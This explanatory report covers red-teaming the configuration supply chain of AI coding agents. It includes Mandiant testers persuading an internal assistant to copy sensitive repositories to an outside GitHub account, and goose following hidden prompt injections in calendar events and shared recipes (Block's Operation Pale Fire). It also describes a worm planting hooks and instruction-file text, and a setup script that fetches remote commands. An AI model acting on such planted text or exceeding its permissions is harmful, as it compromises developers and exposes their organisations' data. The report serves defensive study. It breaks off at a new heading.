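# Red-teaming the supply chain of AI agents: staged campaigns, failed payloads and disclosure to vendors

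## What a coding agent loads, and why its configuration is a supply chain

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands, on a developer's machine or on a build server (a shared computer that compiles and tests code). Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Before the model starts work, the program loads instructions and settings, much of which come from other people. They are stored in the repository, the folder of source code that developers copy from one another, or in add-ons from public catalogues. Some are prose that the model reads, while others name programs that the agent then starts. These instructions and settings, together with the software packages that those programs need, form the agent supply chain.

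Red-teaming this supply chain means attacking it with permission. Testers plant material that a hostile contributor could plant, track how far it gets, and report what they learn to the people who can fix the weaknesses.

### What the harness reads

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software and configuration that determine what the model reads, which tools it has and when it must ask permission. Anthropic's glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The harness looks for most of its configuration in files with fixed names, so a repository can supply configuration by containing those files.

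| Component | What it holds | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Project conventions and standing requests, in prose | The harness gives the text to the model, which may or may not comply |
| Settings file | Permission rules, environment variables, hooks, sources of plugins | The harness applies it directly |
| Hook | A command, or another kind of handler, for a set moment such as the start of a session | The harness runs it when that moment comes |
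| MCP server | A helper program that gives the agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol | The harness starts a local server as a process; the model reads the descriptions of its tools |
| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts | The model reads it when the task seems to call for it, or when the user invokes it |
| Plugin | A bundle of skills, hooks, MCP servers and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) | Each part takes effect in its own way |

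According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code enforces permission rules, not the model. Text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects what the model attempts but doesn't change what the harness allows. A hostile instruction file therefore has to persuade the model to attempt an action, which must then pass whatever permission check applies to it.

The harness runs a hook automatically at a set point, and the model has no part in the decision. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* presents this as the purpose of the feature, because a team that wants a formatter to run after every edit would rather not depend on the model choosing to run it. That is a good reason to have hooks, but it also means that a cautious model gives no protection against a hostile hook.

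A local MCP server is an ordinary program that the harness starts with a command from the configuration. It also supplies plain-language descriptions of its tools, which the model uses to choose between them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to the protocol, points out that the protocol does not validate this text, so anyone who can write it can steer the model without changing any code. A hostile server can do harm as soon as it starts, or later through what its descriptions lead the model to do. A tester has to treat these as two different attacks, because different defences stop them.

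### One session, from clone to first response

Suppose a developer uses the version-control program Git to clone an unfamiliar repository, which only copies its files to her machine, and then starts Claude Code in the new folder. The files may include a CLAUDE.md, a list of MCP servers in .mcp.json, and a .claude folder with settings, hooks and skills. Those settings have project scope, which means they are stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository controls them. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, they also override her user-level settings where both set the same key. She can override them in a personal settings file for that project, and her employer's managed settings override nearly everything.

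When a user starts an interactive session in a folder she has not yet trusted, a trust prompt asks whether she trusts the folder before the agent works in it. Rules committed to the repository that deny an action, or that require the agent to ask first, apply even before she answers. Rules that allow actions without asking wait for her answer, as do access to extra directories, new plugin sources and most environment variables. This is sensible enough, because a stranger's rule that permits something could do her much more harm than one that forbids something. A few setting values never take effect from a repository. Since version 2.1.257, for instance, a committed file can no longer turn on the mode that skips permission prompts.

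Hooks are not in that list of settings that wait, and Anthropic's glossary refers readers to a separate page for everything that runs before trust. Testing the installed version is a good way to find out when a committed hook first fires, since the version numbers throughout the documentation show how often this behaviour changes.

Once she accepts, the harness can start programs that the repository specifies. The project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt, though Anthropic notes that some sessions skip it. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells monitoring and security products, found that a project's MCP configuration made Codex start a process that the attacker controlled. It also found that a project environment setting in Claude Code made the agent's routine Git checks run a program from the repository. Both happened after the developer had trusted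 the folder but before she had typed a request, and neither needed a response from the model or her approval of a shell command.

The model runs last, after the harness has assembled its context, the text that the model will read: Anthropic's standing instructions, CLAUDE.md as a message after them, the list of available skills, and the names of the MCP tools with any instructions from their servers. The harness sends all this with the developer's first request, and the model responds. Even a model that reliably refuses hostile instructions cannot protect against code that ran during start-up, because that code ran before the model had read anything.

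Other agents apply the trust check at a different point. In a folder that the user has not trusted, Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers, ignores the project's environment files and asks before it runs any tool, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Scripts and build servers run Claude Code in a non-interactive mode, which shows no trust prompt because nobody may be there to read it. For these uses, Anthropic recommends a "bare" start, which leaves out hooks, plugins, MCP servers, instruction files and nearly all skills. Vendors and researchers also disagree about what a user consents to by accepting a trust prompt, a dispute that Adversa AI's *TrustFall* started in May 2026.

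### How common the risky declarations are

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University measured how often public projects contain configuration of this sort that warrants review. (They use "harness" for the configuration layer alone.) They began with 9,295 GitHub repositories, found through topic labels, mentions of configuration files, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They then removed duplicates, repositories with no agent configuration, and those with little or nothing beyond instruction files. Of the 3,171 left, 2,660 were "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 were collections of five or more skills.

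Their scanner, harness-eval, applied 31 candidate rules to the files at a fixed commit, that is, a fixed point in each repository's history. A second program went back to the flagged repositories and tried to derive the same findings again. A language model judged the doubtful cases, and one author reviewed the results by hand. Six rules passed the team's thresholds for number of findings, agreement between the two programs and survival under review. Three of the six concern security:

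- An unpinned MCP package, meaning a declaration that names a package without a version, so that the package manager chooses which version will run. The team found at least one in 260 setups (9.8%).
- A broad execution grant, a setting that approves in advance any command, or anything that goes through a shell, a programming-language interpreter or a similar launcher. 67 setups had one (2.5%).
- A skill that pre-approves tools just as broadly, in 101 setups (3.8%). In Claude Code this approval lasts for the turn in which the skill runs and lapses at the user's next message.

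Some setups had more than one of these, and 409 of 2,660 (15.4%) had at least one. Only 1,063 setups had any MCP configuration, and 24.5% of those contained an unpinned declaration, which is probably the more useful figure for someone choosing where to look first. A repository without MCP servers has none to leave unpinned, so the zero that Kapner and colleagues report for skill collections does not show that collections are safer.

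The human reviewer agreed with the pipeline's labels on 93.3% of the cases, but on only 70.7% of the 157 that had gone to the language model, which is weak agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.23). The disputed cases barely affect the result. With all six rules included, counting every disputed case gives 18.3% of setups, and rejecting them all gives 17.8%.

A different mistake was harder to catch. The scanner treated blanket approval of the file-search command find as permission to run anything, because find can launch other programs. Claude Code does not extend blanket approval to those uses of the command. The second program made the same mistake, so the two agreed perfectly and were both wrong. Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings after checking the documentation. Agreement between two tools from one team is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who regularly scans configuration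 will also run into similar misreadings, because a setting's meaning depends on the program that reads it and on that program's version.

### Why a declaration is not yet a compromise

None of these 409 setups is known to have harmed anybody. Kapner and colleagues separate three layers of evidence. They measured whether a declaration exists and consulted agents' documentation for what it means, but did not measure whether real deployments act on it.

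Declaring an unpinned MCP package leads to a compromise only if several further steps succeed. Somebody has to publish a hostile version under that name, for example by taking over a maintainer's account. The developer's machine has to fetch that version, but package managers often reuse a copy they already have. The developer has to open the project in an agent that reads the declaration, then trust the folder and approve the server if the agent asks. The new process then has to find something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Pinning the version stops the machine from fetching a newly published hostile version of the package, but the packages it depends on can still change unless a lockfile, a record of exact versions, fixes those too.

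A broad execution grant does no harm until an instruction leads the agent to issue a harmful command. That instruction could come from prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The grant then removes the request for approval that might have stopped the command. A rule that denies the command, or a sandbox that isolates it from files and the network, could still stop it.

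Static alarms can be badly misleading, as an experimental rule in the study showed. The rule searched for chains of components in which one accessed credentials and another reached the network, a typical pattern in data theft. It flagged six repositories, all of them false alarms. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, and in the sixth, the rule had misclassified the counting of tokens (the word fragments that models process) as access to a credential.

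So 15.4% is best read as the share of publicly advertised setups in which a reviewer would question at least one choice, not the share that are exploitable. It doesn't cover private company configurations, which the team never saw and which could be better or worse.

### Dependencies that no single file shows

Kapner and colleagues looked at one repository at a time. But a skill can depend on another skill, which depends on a software package or an outside service, and the person who installs the first may never see the rest. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced these links on a much larger scale in *Skills Are Not Islands*. In June 2026 they took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files on GitHub, and retrieved 1,434,046 of the 1.64 million skills it listed.

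Skills rarely state what they depend on. Almost all have a name and a description, because the agent needs those to know when a skill applies, but only 20.12% carry a version and 1.40% have any field that could declare a dependency. Jia and colleagues wrote a program that looks for evidence of dependencies in each skill's prose, header and scripts, keeps the well-supported ones, and follows them from skill to skill. Tested on 500 skill documents that two researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.95 on F1, which combines the share of its findings that were correct with the share of real dependencies it found.

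By this count, 36.60% of skills depend directly on something else: 8.92% on another skill, 15.48% on a package and 22.25% on an outside service such as an MCP server, with some overlap. A skill that reuses another also inherits its dependencies, and 22.42% of skills with dependencies acquire packages only this way. The npm package rimraf is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it without naming it. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declared no packages of its own but brought in 1,754 through the three skills it reused. Counts this high come from a long tail, and at the median a skill has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

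A skill's name is little help in tracing it, because 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and nearly all skills that share a name have different contents. A reviewer who approves a skill by name may be approving a different skill from the one the agent will load.

Jia and colleagues also found 194 skills that contained, or could reach, skills that security firms had publicly reported as malicious. In 26 of those cases the connection ran only through dependencies. The paper's prose gives this as 13.40% "of skills", but it is 13.40% of the 194. In one public repository the team found surviving copies of a skill that others had already reported as malicious, and they notified the developers. For broader warning signs, such as text patterns that suggest remote code execution or credential theft, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only in their dependencies.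 Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are reasons to audit a skill, not confirmed flaws, so the percentages are better evidence of where to look than of how much danger there is. They are fairly persuasive evidence that reading only the one file a user installs misses most of these patterns.

### Attacks on agent configuration in 2026

Criminals have already exploited the configuration of coding agents. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) reports the security firm's own analysis of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads itself) that targeted npm, PyPI and other package registries. It got in by an old method, a malicious package that ran code during installation. The worm then searched the developer's home directory for the configuration of coding agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Where an agent supported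 hooks, the worm added one that ran the malware at the start of every session and left the developer's own hooks working. Where an agent relied on instruction files, it added text telling the model to run the same program. The attackers evidently understood the difference between instructing a harness and persuading a model. The worm also stole credentials and used stolen GitHub tokens to spread to other repositories the developer could reach. Tenable sells security products, which is a reason for caution about its claim that no other class of file offers attackers so much, but its analysis of the code does not depend on that claim. The post does not say how many machines were infected.

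### Red-teaming and its neighbours

A red team plays an adversary, with the permission of the target's owner. It starts from an objective that a real attacker might have, such as reading a dummy credential on a build server, and tries to reach it by a realistic route, within written limits on what it may touch. It then reports how far it got and which defence stopped it, or should have. It also tests the people and procedures around the software, including whether anyone notices the attempt.

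Vulnerability research on one product is narrower than red-teaming, since it only tests whether a particular version of a program has a flaw. A researcher can usually do it alone, on her own machine, and the result is a bug report. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* is an example. It covers flaws that let a repository's code run before the trust prompt, which Anthropic had patched by 16 December 2025. Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming because it also needs the owner's permission and touches live systems, but its aim is to find as many exploitable weaknesses as possible in the systems and period the client names. Firms use "penetration testing" and "red-teaming" loosely, so the contract is a better guide than the report's title to which kind of work was done.

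Automated benchmarks run a fixed set of attacks against an agent and report how often they succeed. Kapner and colleagues cite Skill-Inject, which measures how agents respond to instructions injected into skills, and note that it doesn't measure how common such skills are. Benchmarks let researchers compare models and track results from month to month, but they don't include a security team, an employer's policy or a colleague who reviews the change. Confusingly, some academic papers also use "red teaming" to mean the automated generation of attacks.

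Each kind of security work treats the unpinned MCP server differently. A prevalence study counts how many repositories declare one. A vulnerability researcher checks whether the harness starts the server before the user has approved it, and a penetration tester lists it among the client's other weak points. A benchmark would measure how often the model obeys a hostile tool description. A red team, with the client's agreement, might put a harmless replacement for the package in the client's private registry and see whether it ever starts on a build server and how long it takes someone to investigate.

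## How a staged campaign is built

Testers plan and monitor each step of a staged campaign separately, because the client needs to know why an attack failed. Suppose a red team puts a harmless replacement package in a client's private registry. First the build server has to fetch the package, then the agent's harness has to start it. The package then has to find the dummy credential that the client left for it and send that credential to a machine the testers control. Without that monitoring, if nothing arrived, the testers would know only that some step had failed. The cause could be luck, such as the build server reusing an old copy of the package, or a working defence, such as a firewall blocking the outgoing traffic.

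### Objective, stage and campaign

The objective is the result the testers try to reach, stated precisely enough that everyone can agree afterwards whether they reached it. "Read the dummy credential on the build server" is a usable objective, while "see whether the agent is secure" is too vague. A stage is one step of the attack, with its own precondition and an observable sign of success. A campaign is a series of attempts that share one objective and one route to the target. Testers who reword a planted instruction and try again are still in the same campaign. If they switch from planting it in the registry to planting it in a plugin, they have begun a new one, because the attack now has different preconditions.

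Before they begin, testers write down the precondition of each stage, so that if the stage fails they can check whether it was met before they blame the payload (the content they planted). They also choose a sign of success that they or the client can see, such as a log entry or a request to a server, and that ideally appears only if the stage has succeeded. Finally, they name the defence that might stop the stage, so that the client can learn something about a particular control from a failure.

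Researchers who run benchmarks also need to know whether an agent saw the planted text, because an agent that never opened the poisoned file would otherwise look as robust as one that read the file and ignored it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, a language model judges each run through a series of checks. One of the first is whether the agent saw the text. If it did but didn't carry out the attack, the judge looks at whether the agent showed no sign of noticing, followed a conflicting source with more authority, or handed the decision to the user.

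There are ready-made lists of stages. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted one from conventional security, where a "kill chain" is the sequence of steps that an intruder goes through. Their version has seven:

1. Initial access, which ends when the planted text has entered the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation, which means getting the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
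3. Reconnaissance. A conventional intruder does this before breaking in, but here the planted text has the agent do it from the inside.
4. Persistence, so that the attack outlasts the session.
5. Command and control, a channel through which the attacker sends new orders.
6. Lateral movement to other programs, machines or users.
7. Actions on the objective, such as theft.

Brodt and colleagues offer the list as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers skip, merge and reorder the stages. For instance, an attacker can skip the second stage if the planted text contains only instructions that the model would follow anyway. The researchers reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents to show that attacks with many stages do happen. Their abstract gives a count of at least 21 attacks that crossed four or more stages, but their introduction gives at least 15, so the exact number is uncertain.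 The count also can't show how long a typical attack is, because they chose prominent cases.

Their list covers only attacks triggered by a prompt. It seems to leave out hostile hooks, which the harness runs without calling the model, and MCP servers that do their damage at startup. Testers of an agent's supply chain therefore usually have to write their own list of stages for each attack route, and a good list separates what the harness does from what the model does.

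### Starting outside, or from an assumed compromise

Testers can start outside the organisation, with only what a stranger would have. Or they can start from an assumed compromise, where the client gives them a position an attacker might have reached, such as a hostile skill already installed on a developer's laptop.

A campaign that starts from outside tests delivery, including the mail filters, calendar settings and human habits that could keep an outsider from reaching the agent. If an early stage fails, however, the later ones go untested, and a client could pay for weeks of work without learning whether anyone would notice a theft. Starting from an assumed compromise lets testers spend their time on the later stages, but it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get that far.

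Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an assessment by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which testers had direct access to an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and build pipelines. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to their own external GitHub repository. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories there. This is strong evidence that the assistant had more freedom than it should have had, but not evidence of how an outsider would have gained access to it.

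Academic studies often make the same kind of assumption. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) covers what happens once a poisoned skill has entered an agent's context. It assumes that the agent found and loaded the skill, and leaves testing that step to future work. This is a reasonable way to isolate one part of the problem, but a success rate measured after loading is not the chance that a published skill will harm someone.

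Testers also have to decide how hard to try to avoid detection. Sophos, a security company, had an AI agent attack from within its internal network. It describes the exercise as a deliberately noisy penetration test that favoured coverage and speed over stealth, and it welcomed the many alerts that followed. A team that wants to know whether defenders would notice a careful intruder has to work more quietly, and usually more slowly.

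### Operation Pale Fire: the search for a way in

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* is the fullest public account of a staged campaign against a coding agent. Block is a financial technology company that developed goose, an open-source agent for coding and general office work. Employees connect goose to other services through MCP extensions, and goose comes with a tool that runs commands on the user's machine. In an operation called Pale Fire, Block's offensive security team asked how attackers could use goose to compromise the company's employees.

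The team turned that broad question into a testable objective. It wanted to start from outside and get a first program running on an employee's laptop, according to Conference Intel's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* (2026), a record of the team's talk at the security conference BSidesSF. The team also wanted to carry out the whole operation, whereas earlier work had often stopped at a proof of concept.

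The date of the operation is uncertain. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, a written summary of a recorded talk by the team, places it in the autumn of 2024. But it mentions employees who used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so at least part of the operation probably took place after that autumn.

The team first surveyed the extensions that employees commonly used, looking for any that would bring untrusted content into the agent's context. It chose one for Google Calendar, which let people ask goose what was on their schedule. Anyone outside the company could add an event to an employee's calendar without triggering the usual email. An outsider could therefore write text that goose would later read, bypassing the company's mail filters.

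Researchers have since automated part of this search. *PI-Hunter* (2026) explores an agent's environment for the paths by which planted instructions get in. In one test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using ordinary tools, it found 83.4% of malicious sources, compared with 25.5% for the baseline. But that test began with attacks already in place. Block's team had to work out which extensions its colleagues actually used and whether strangers could write to them, and much of that depends on knowing the company.

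### The first campaign: calendar invitations

The team put a prompt injection, hidden from human readers, in the description of a calendar event and worded it as a request to update the calendar extension. If goose complied, it would download and run a program from the team's server. The program imitated an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other valuable data. The team modelled it on one that Block's threat intelligence staff had seen criminals use.

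The campaign divides into five stages.

| Stage | Precondition | Sign of success | Defence that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event appears on an employee's calendar | Outsiders can add events | The event is visible there | A policy that hides events from unknown senders |
| goose reads the event | The employee asks about the day, and the extension fetches the right dates | The planted text appears in the session's record | A filter on what extensions return |
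| The model follows the planted text | The model takes the text for a genuine request | goose attempts a command | The model's own caution, or a detector for prompt injection |
| goose fetches and starts the program | goose may run commands and reach the network | A request reaches the team's server | A confirmation prompt, a list of permitted commands, or network limits |
| The program imitates a theft | The program runs on the laptop | Activity in the team's controlled environment, or an alert | Monitoring of the laptop and a quick response |

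The team sent its invitations at 8 a.m. Pacific time for a meeting at 9 a.m. the same day, worded to encourage people to ask goose about their calendar. After about 50 invitations, it reached Google's limit. The team had not encountered this limit in rehearsal because it doesn't apply to invitations within one organisation. It kept sending about 50 a day, but after roughly five days its server had received no requests.

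That request was the only sign of success that Block describes for this campaign, and it depended on all of the first four stages. Without it, the team couldn't tell which of the four had failed. The model had a chance to refuse the payload only where somebody asked goose about the right day, so the some 250 unanswered invitations don't count as 250 failures of the payload. Estimating how often a payload works takes repeated trials of the payload stage alone.

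Afterwards the team found several possible reasons for the failure. The calendar extension had been fully updated during the campaign and now often requested the wrong range of dates, so goose never received the planted event. Employees could choose among many models from different vendors, and text that worked on one might fail on another. ZenML adds that the team had tuned its text to Claude Sonnet 3.5, and that the text had little effect for employees who used Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4. The team's tests had also been too easy, because the test calendars held two or three events while those of real employees usually held eight to ten, which surrounded the planted text with much more material.

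Worryingly few of these obstacles were defences. Google's limit on invitations may well exist to deter abuse, and newer models may have been harder to fool. But the extension update stopped the attack by introducing a fault, and that protection would disappear as soon as somebody fixed it. Reporting only that the calendar attack failed would have given Block false reassurance.

### The second campaign: shared recipes

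The team concluded that text arriving through a tool was too unreliable, so it looked for a way to reach the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request and tends to give more weight. It found one in goose's recipes, which are packages of extensions, prompts and settings that users can share through a link. When someone opened the link, goose added the recipe's text to the system prompt and showed the user little of what it had loaded. Loading the text as configuration, much like loading a plugin, made the attack less dependent on a particular model, extension or version of goose.

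The red team still used calendar invitations, which now contained a link to a poisoned recipe and a link to a video meeting to make the event look genuine. The recipe's harmful instructions were again invisible to a human reader. ZenML recounts that the first people to join the meeting caught the team unprepared, and that the team had slides ready for a later one. Team members then ran what looked like an internal training session and walked the attendees through running the recipe. This went far beyond a purely technical attack and raised questions of consent that the calendar events alone had barely raised.

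This time several requests reached the team's server, but no sign followed that the imitation infostealer had run. The cause was a small typo in the planted instructions, which stopped goose from fetching and starting the program. According to ZenML, goose had silently corrected the mistake during rehearsal, so the team hadn't noticed it. (ZenML places the typo in the final program's script. Block's own account, which is the better authority, places it in the prompt injection.)

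ZenML mentions that the link to the recipe passed through a website under the team's control. That would explain why requests arrived even if goose never fetched the program, since the server would have recorded people opening the link. In the first campaign, the team heard nothing back and couldn't tell why. In the second, it briefly mistook success at one stage for success at a later one. Separate signals for a person opening the recipe, goose attempting the command and the program starting would have prevented both problems.

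Even so, the result was much more informative than the first. Employees had accepted an outsider's meeting as an internal one and run an outsider's recipe, so the human part of the attack worked. The technical part had failed because of a typo that a real attacker would fix in a minute. The team fixed it and kept sending invitations, but the limit of 50 a day slowed the search for another willing audience.

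### The third campaign: a bug report

For its last attempt, the team wanted a target with a good reason to open a recipe, and a route with no daily limit. It contacted goose's developers through public channels and reported a bug in how recipes displayed Arabic, which reads from right to left. One member of the team knew enough about such text to make the problem look real. A developer who set out to reproduce the bug ran the recipe as part of the work, and the imitation infostealer started on that employee's laptop. (Some summaries of the talk speak of laptops in the plural, but Block claims only one.)

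The developer was doing the job well, since someone who maintains a feature has to open the files that supposedly break it. Advice never to run anything from a stranger would make that job impossible. A disposable machine for reproducing bugs, with no credentials on it, would be a more useful precaution. The team would have to change how it works to adopt this, which improving goose's model would not accomplish.

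The team changed its route twice. It left the calendar events because the technical stages were unreliable, and it turned to the developers because delivery was slow. The last route succeeded but was not necessarily the best, because the training session might have compromised several machines if its instructions had been free of the typo from the start. A team that had recorded only the three outcomes (failure, failure, success) could easily miss this.

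### What the defenders saw, and what Block changed

Block's monitoring raised an alert shortly after the third campaign began. The company's detection and response team isolated the affected laptop and contacted the red team. ZenML describes this contact as part of deconfliction, in which defenders check whether suspicious activity belongs to an authorised test. The two teams then reconstructed the sequence together, from the agent's instructions to what happened on the laptop.

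ZenML reports that the alert came from the suspicious behaviour of the imitation infostealer, a type of malware that Block's existing controls already looked for. This was a success for the defenders, and it shows that existing monitoring can catch an attack that arrives by a new route. Block doesn't say how long "shortly" was or whether the program had finished its work. The result also wouldn't carry over to every attack on an agent. Mandiant's testers got an assistant to use its own permissions to send code to an approved site, and a tool that watches for infostealers might well have missed that. Block acknowledges a need for better visibility of how agents interact with the machines they run on.

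The changes apply at different points along the chain. Events from unknown outside senders now appear on an employee's main calendar only after the employee acknowledges them in some way. goose now shows the instructions in a recipe when a user loads it, and removes the kind of hidden text the team used. Its developers have also added a first version of a prompt injection detector. The defenders improved their records of what agents do, linked those records to events on the laptop, and wrote procedures for investigating attacks that involve an agent.

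According to ZenML's account of the talk, the team found that open-source detectors for prompt injection raised too many false alarms. It got better results from its own classifier, followed by a language model that examined the doubtful cases. Block also built a detector for malicious commands and restricted which commands goose may run, since many users need only a few. In a later joint exercise, attackers and defenders found that the text hidden from human readers appeared in the logs as odd characters, which the defenders could search for. In a review of the company's internal catalogue of extensions, one then turned out to let goose share documents with outsiders, which an attacker could have used to steal data without malware.

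The change to the calendar would have made the first two campaigns much harder, but it would not have affected the third, which arrived as a bug report. A visible recipe might have warned the developer, or it might have made no difference, because a person debugging a recipe expects odd contents and intends to run it anyway. Laptop monitoring and command limits apply however the payload arrives, so they would probably have mattered most. Block concludes that no single control would have prevented the attack. It doesn't report repeating any of the campaigns after the changes.

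### A clean repository with a harmful sequence

In June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration with a very different design. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. The agent followed the setup notes, hit a routine error and applied the documented remedy. The remedy started a script that fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it. This gave the attacker remote control of the machine, with all the permissions of the developer's account.

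No step looked alarming alone, and the harm came from the order of the steps. The planted text in Pale Fire had to persuade the model to do something odd in the middle of a question about a calendar, but Claude Code received no odd request. A user wanted the project to work, and the agent followed its instructions for making it work. In the terms of Brodt and colleagues, the attack needed no privilege escalation, and a detector that looks for suspicious instructions might have flagged nothing. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have compromised her machine too, so part of the weakness is much older than coding agents. The agent carries out the steps faster and removes a person who might have paused over the script.

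Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it. The repository did not contain the final command, but it did contain the script that fetched and ran it. A careful reviewer could object to a script that runs whatever an outside server returns, even without knowing what that will be. Their better point is that the content can change at any time, so a review that finds the fetched command harmless doesn't show that it will stay harmless. 0DIN advertises a scanner alongside the post, which is a reason to treat the broadest claims with some care.

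They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. That would help a user who reads the output. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) puts more emphasis on limits that work even when nobody reads the output: a sandbox, restrictions on outgoing connections, and keeping secrets away from the agent. These limits act on the later stages, where the attack does look unusual, and they don't depend on anyone recognising a malicious instruction.

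The demonstration didn't cover delivery, since it began after the developer had chosen to clone the repository and let the agent set it up. Hall and Engelbrecht plausibly suggest that an attacker could spread the link through a job advertisement, a tutorial or a message, but they didn't try it. They also don't report how many attempts they made or which permission settings they used. These omissions are acceptable in a proof of concept, which is meant to show that a chain of events is possible.

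### What a staged test adds, and what one engagement leaves open

Block's team ran its campaign on ordinary staff, with real calendars and defenders on duty. It found that employees would join a stranger's meeting, that the calendar extension had started to fetch the wrong dates, and that existing monitoring would catch the theft. Most of these findings came from attempts that failed. A proof of concept, such as a filmed run of a poisoned recipe on the team's own laptop, would have established the flaw in goose but revealed none of this.

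Dividing an attack into stages also shows where a defence could have stopped it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of staged prompt injection against two commercial agents, makes this point about automated auditors, programs that watch an agent and can block its next action. A session mixes normal and harmful steps, so confirming that the attack succeeded overall doesn't identify the action at which an auditor had enough evidence to stop it. The study therefore splits each session into separate actions for the auditor to judge. A human red team can similarly ask, for each stage, what the defenders could have known at that moment.

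One engagement can't establish how often an attack would work. *Blocking at the Boundary* ends up with 479 pairs of sessions, each matching an attack with the harmless session it came from, and warns that they demonstrate only feasibility because the selection kept successful attacks. Pale Fire has a similar bias on a much smaller scale, since the team kept changing its approach until something worked. It compromised one developer, which proves that the route exists but is far too little to estimate how many other developers would have run the recipe.

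It is also hard to say which change made the difference. The third campaign had a new target, a new pretext and a new means of delivery, and the team had also corrected its typo. A red team can rarely change one thing at a time, as a controlled experiment would, because an employee who has seen one strange invitation will look harder at the next.

The results also go out of date quickly. The models Block's employees were using have since been replaced several times, and ZenML notes that the context limits that hampered the first campaign may no longer apply. That could make the old attack easier, because a full calendar would no longer crowd out the planted text, but better training against prompt injection could make it harder. Finding out would require running the same stages again on the current models.

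## What a failed payload shows, and when to try again

A payload that seems to have failed may never have reached the agent, or it may have run and set off an alarm a minute later. Testers therefore work out where an attempt stopped before they credit a defence or try again.

### Five places where an attempt can stop

| Where the attempt stopped | Sign in the records | What it reveals about the defences |
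|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | The planted file, package or message is missing from the place where the agent would look | Perhaps a filter worked, but a sending limit, a cached copy or a tester's mistake would look the same |
| Delivered but not read | The material is in place, but the session's record doesn't contain its text | Usually nothing, since no defence had to act |
| Read but refused | The text is in the session's record, and the agent declines, warns the user or carries on without acting on it | The model may have resisted this payload on this occasion |
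| Attempted but broken | The agent starts the planted action, which ends in an error or a timeout | Nothing reassuring, since the agent complied |
| Executed but caught | The payload runs, and an alert or a blocked connection follows | A control worked, though perhaps after some damage |

For a hook or an MCP server's start-up command, "read" means that the harness parsed the setting, and any refusal comes from a trust check rather than the model. If an agent requests a command and a permission rule denies it, the attempt counts as caught by a defence even though nothing ran, so the log has to contain both the request and the denial.

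Testers can use a control to check whether text reaches the agent and whether the agent reads it. They plant a harmless sentence where the payload would go and look for it in the session's record. In Operation Pale Fire, this control would probably have revealed that the calendar extension was fetching the wrong dates.

Refusals are harder to identify. A model that doesn't follow a payload may have recognised the attack, overlooked the text among everything else it read, or considered the text irrelevant to the task. These look the same in a log that contains only commands, but only a model that recognised the attack is likely to resist it again.

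What a team could learn from another attempt depends on where the last one stopped. If the agent never read the payload, the team still doesn't know how the model would respond to it. If the model refused, repeats measure how reliably it refuses. If the attempt broke, the later defences remain untested. If the defenders caught it, the team already has its main finding, and a repeat would mostly test whether they notice again.

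A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if it reached that defence and would probably have succeeded without it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a defence in a way that lets readers apply this rule. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle a user's email, chats and files, on a real server with test accounts, and gave each of five models the same 169 attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. They recorded the tool calls the agent proposed as well as those that ran, and where possible they checked for side effects such as sent emails.

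With GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, 46 of the 169 attacks (27.2%) succeeded. Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for planted instructions and a gate that blocks suspicious tool calls or passes them to a person. When they reran the attacks with this defence, none succeeded. But 123 had also failed without it, so nearly all the evidence in its favour comes from the other 46. The researchers had also written some of the gate's rules for the resources that the attacks targeted, and they don't claim that it would protect agents in general. The defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls during ordinary tasks, so it didn't stop the attacks by blocking tool calls indiscriminately.

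### What researchers count as a failure

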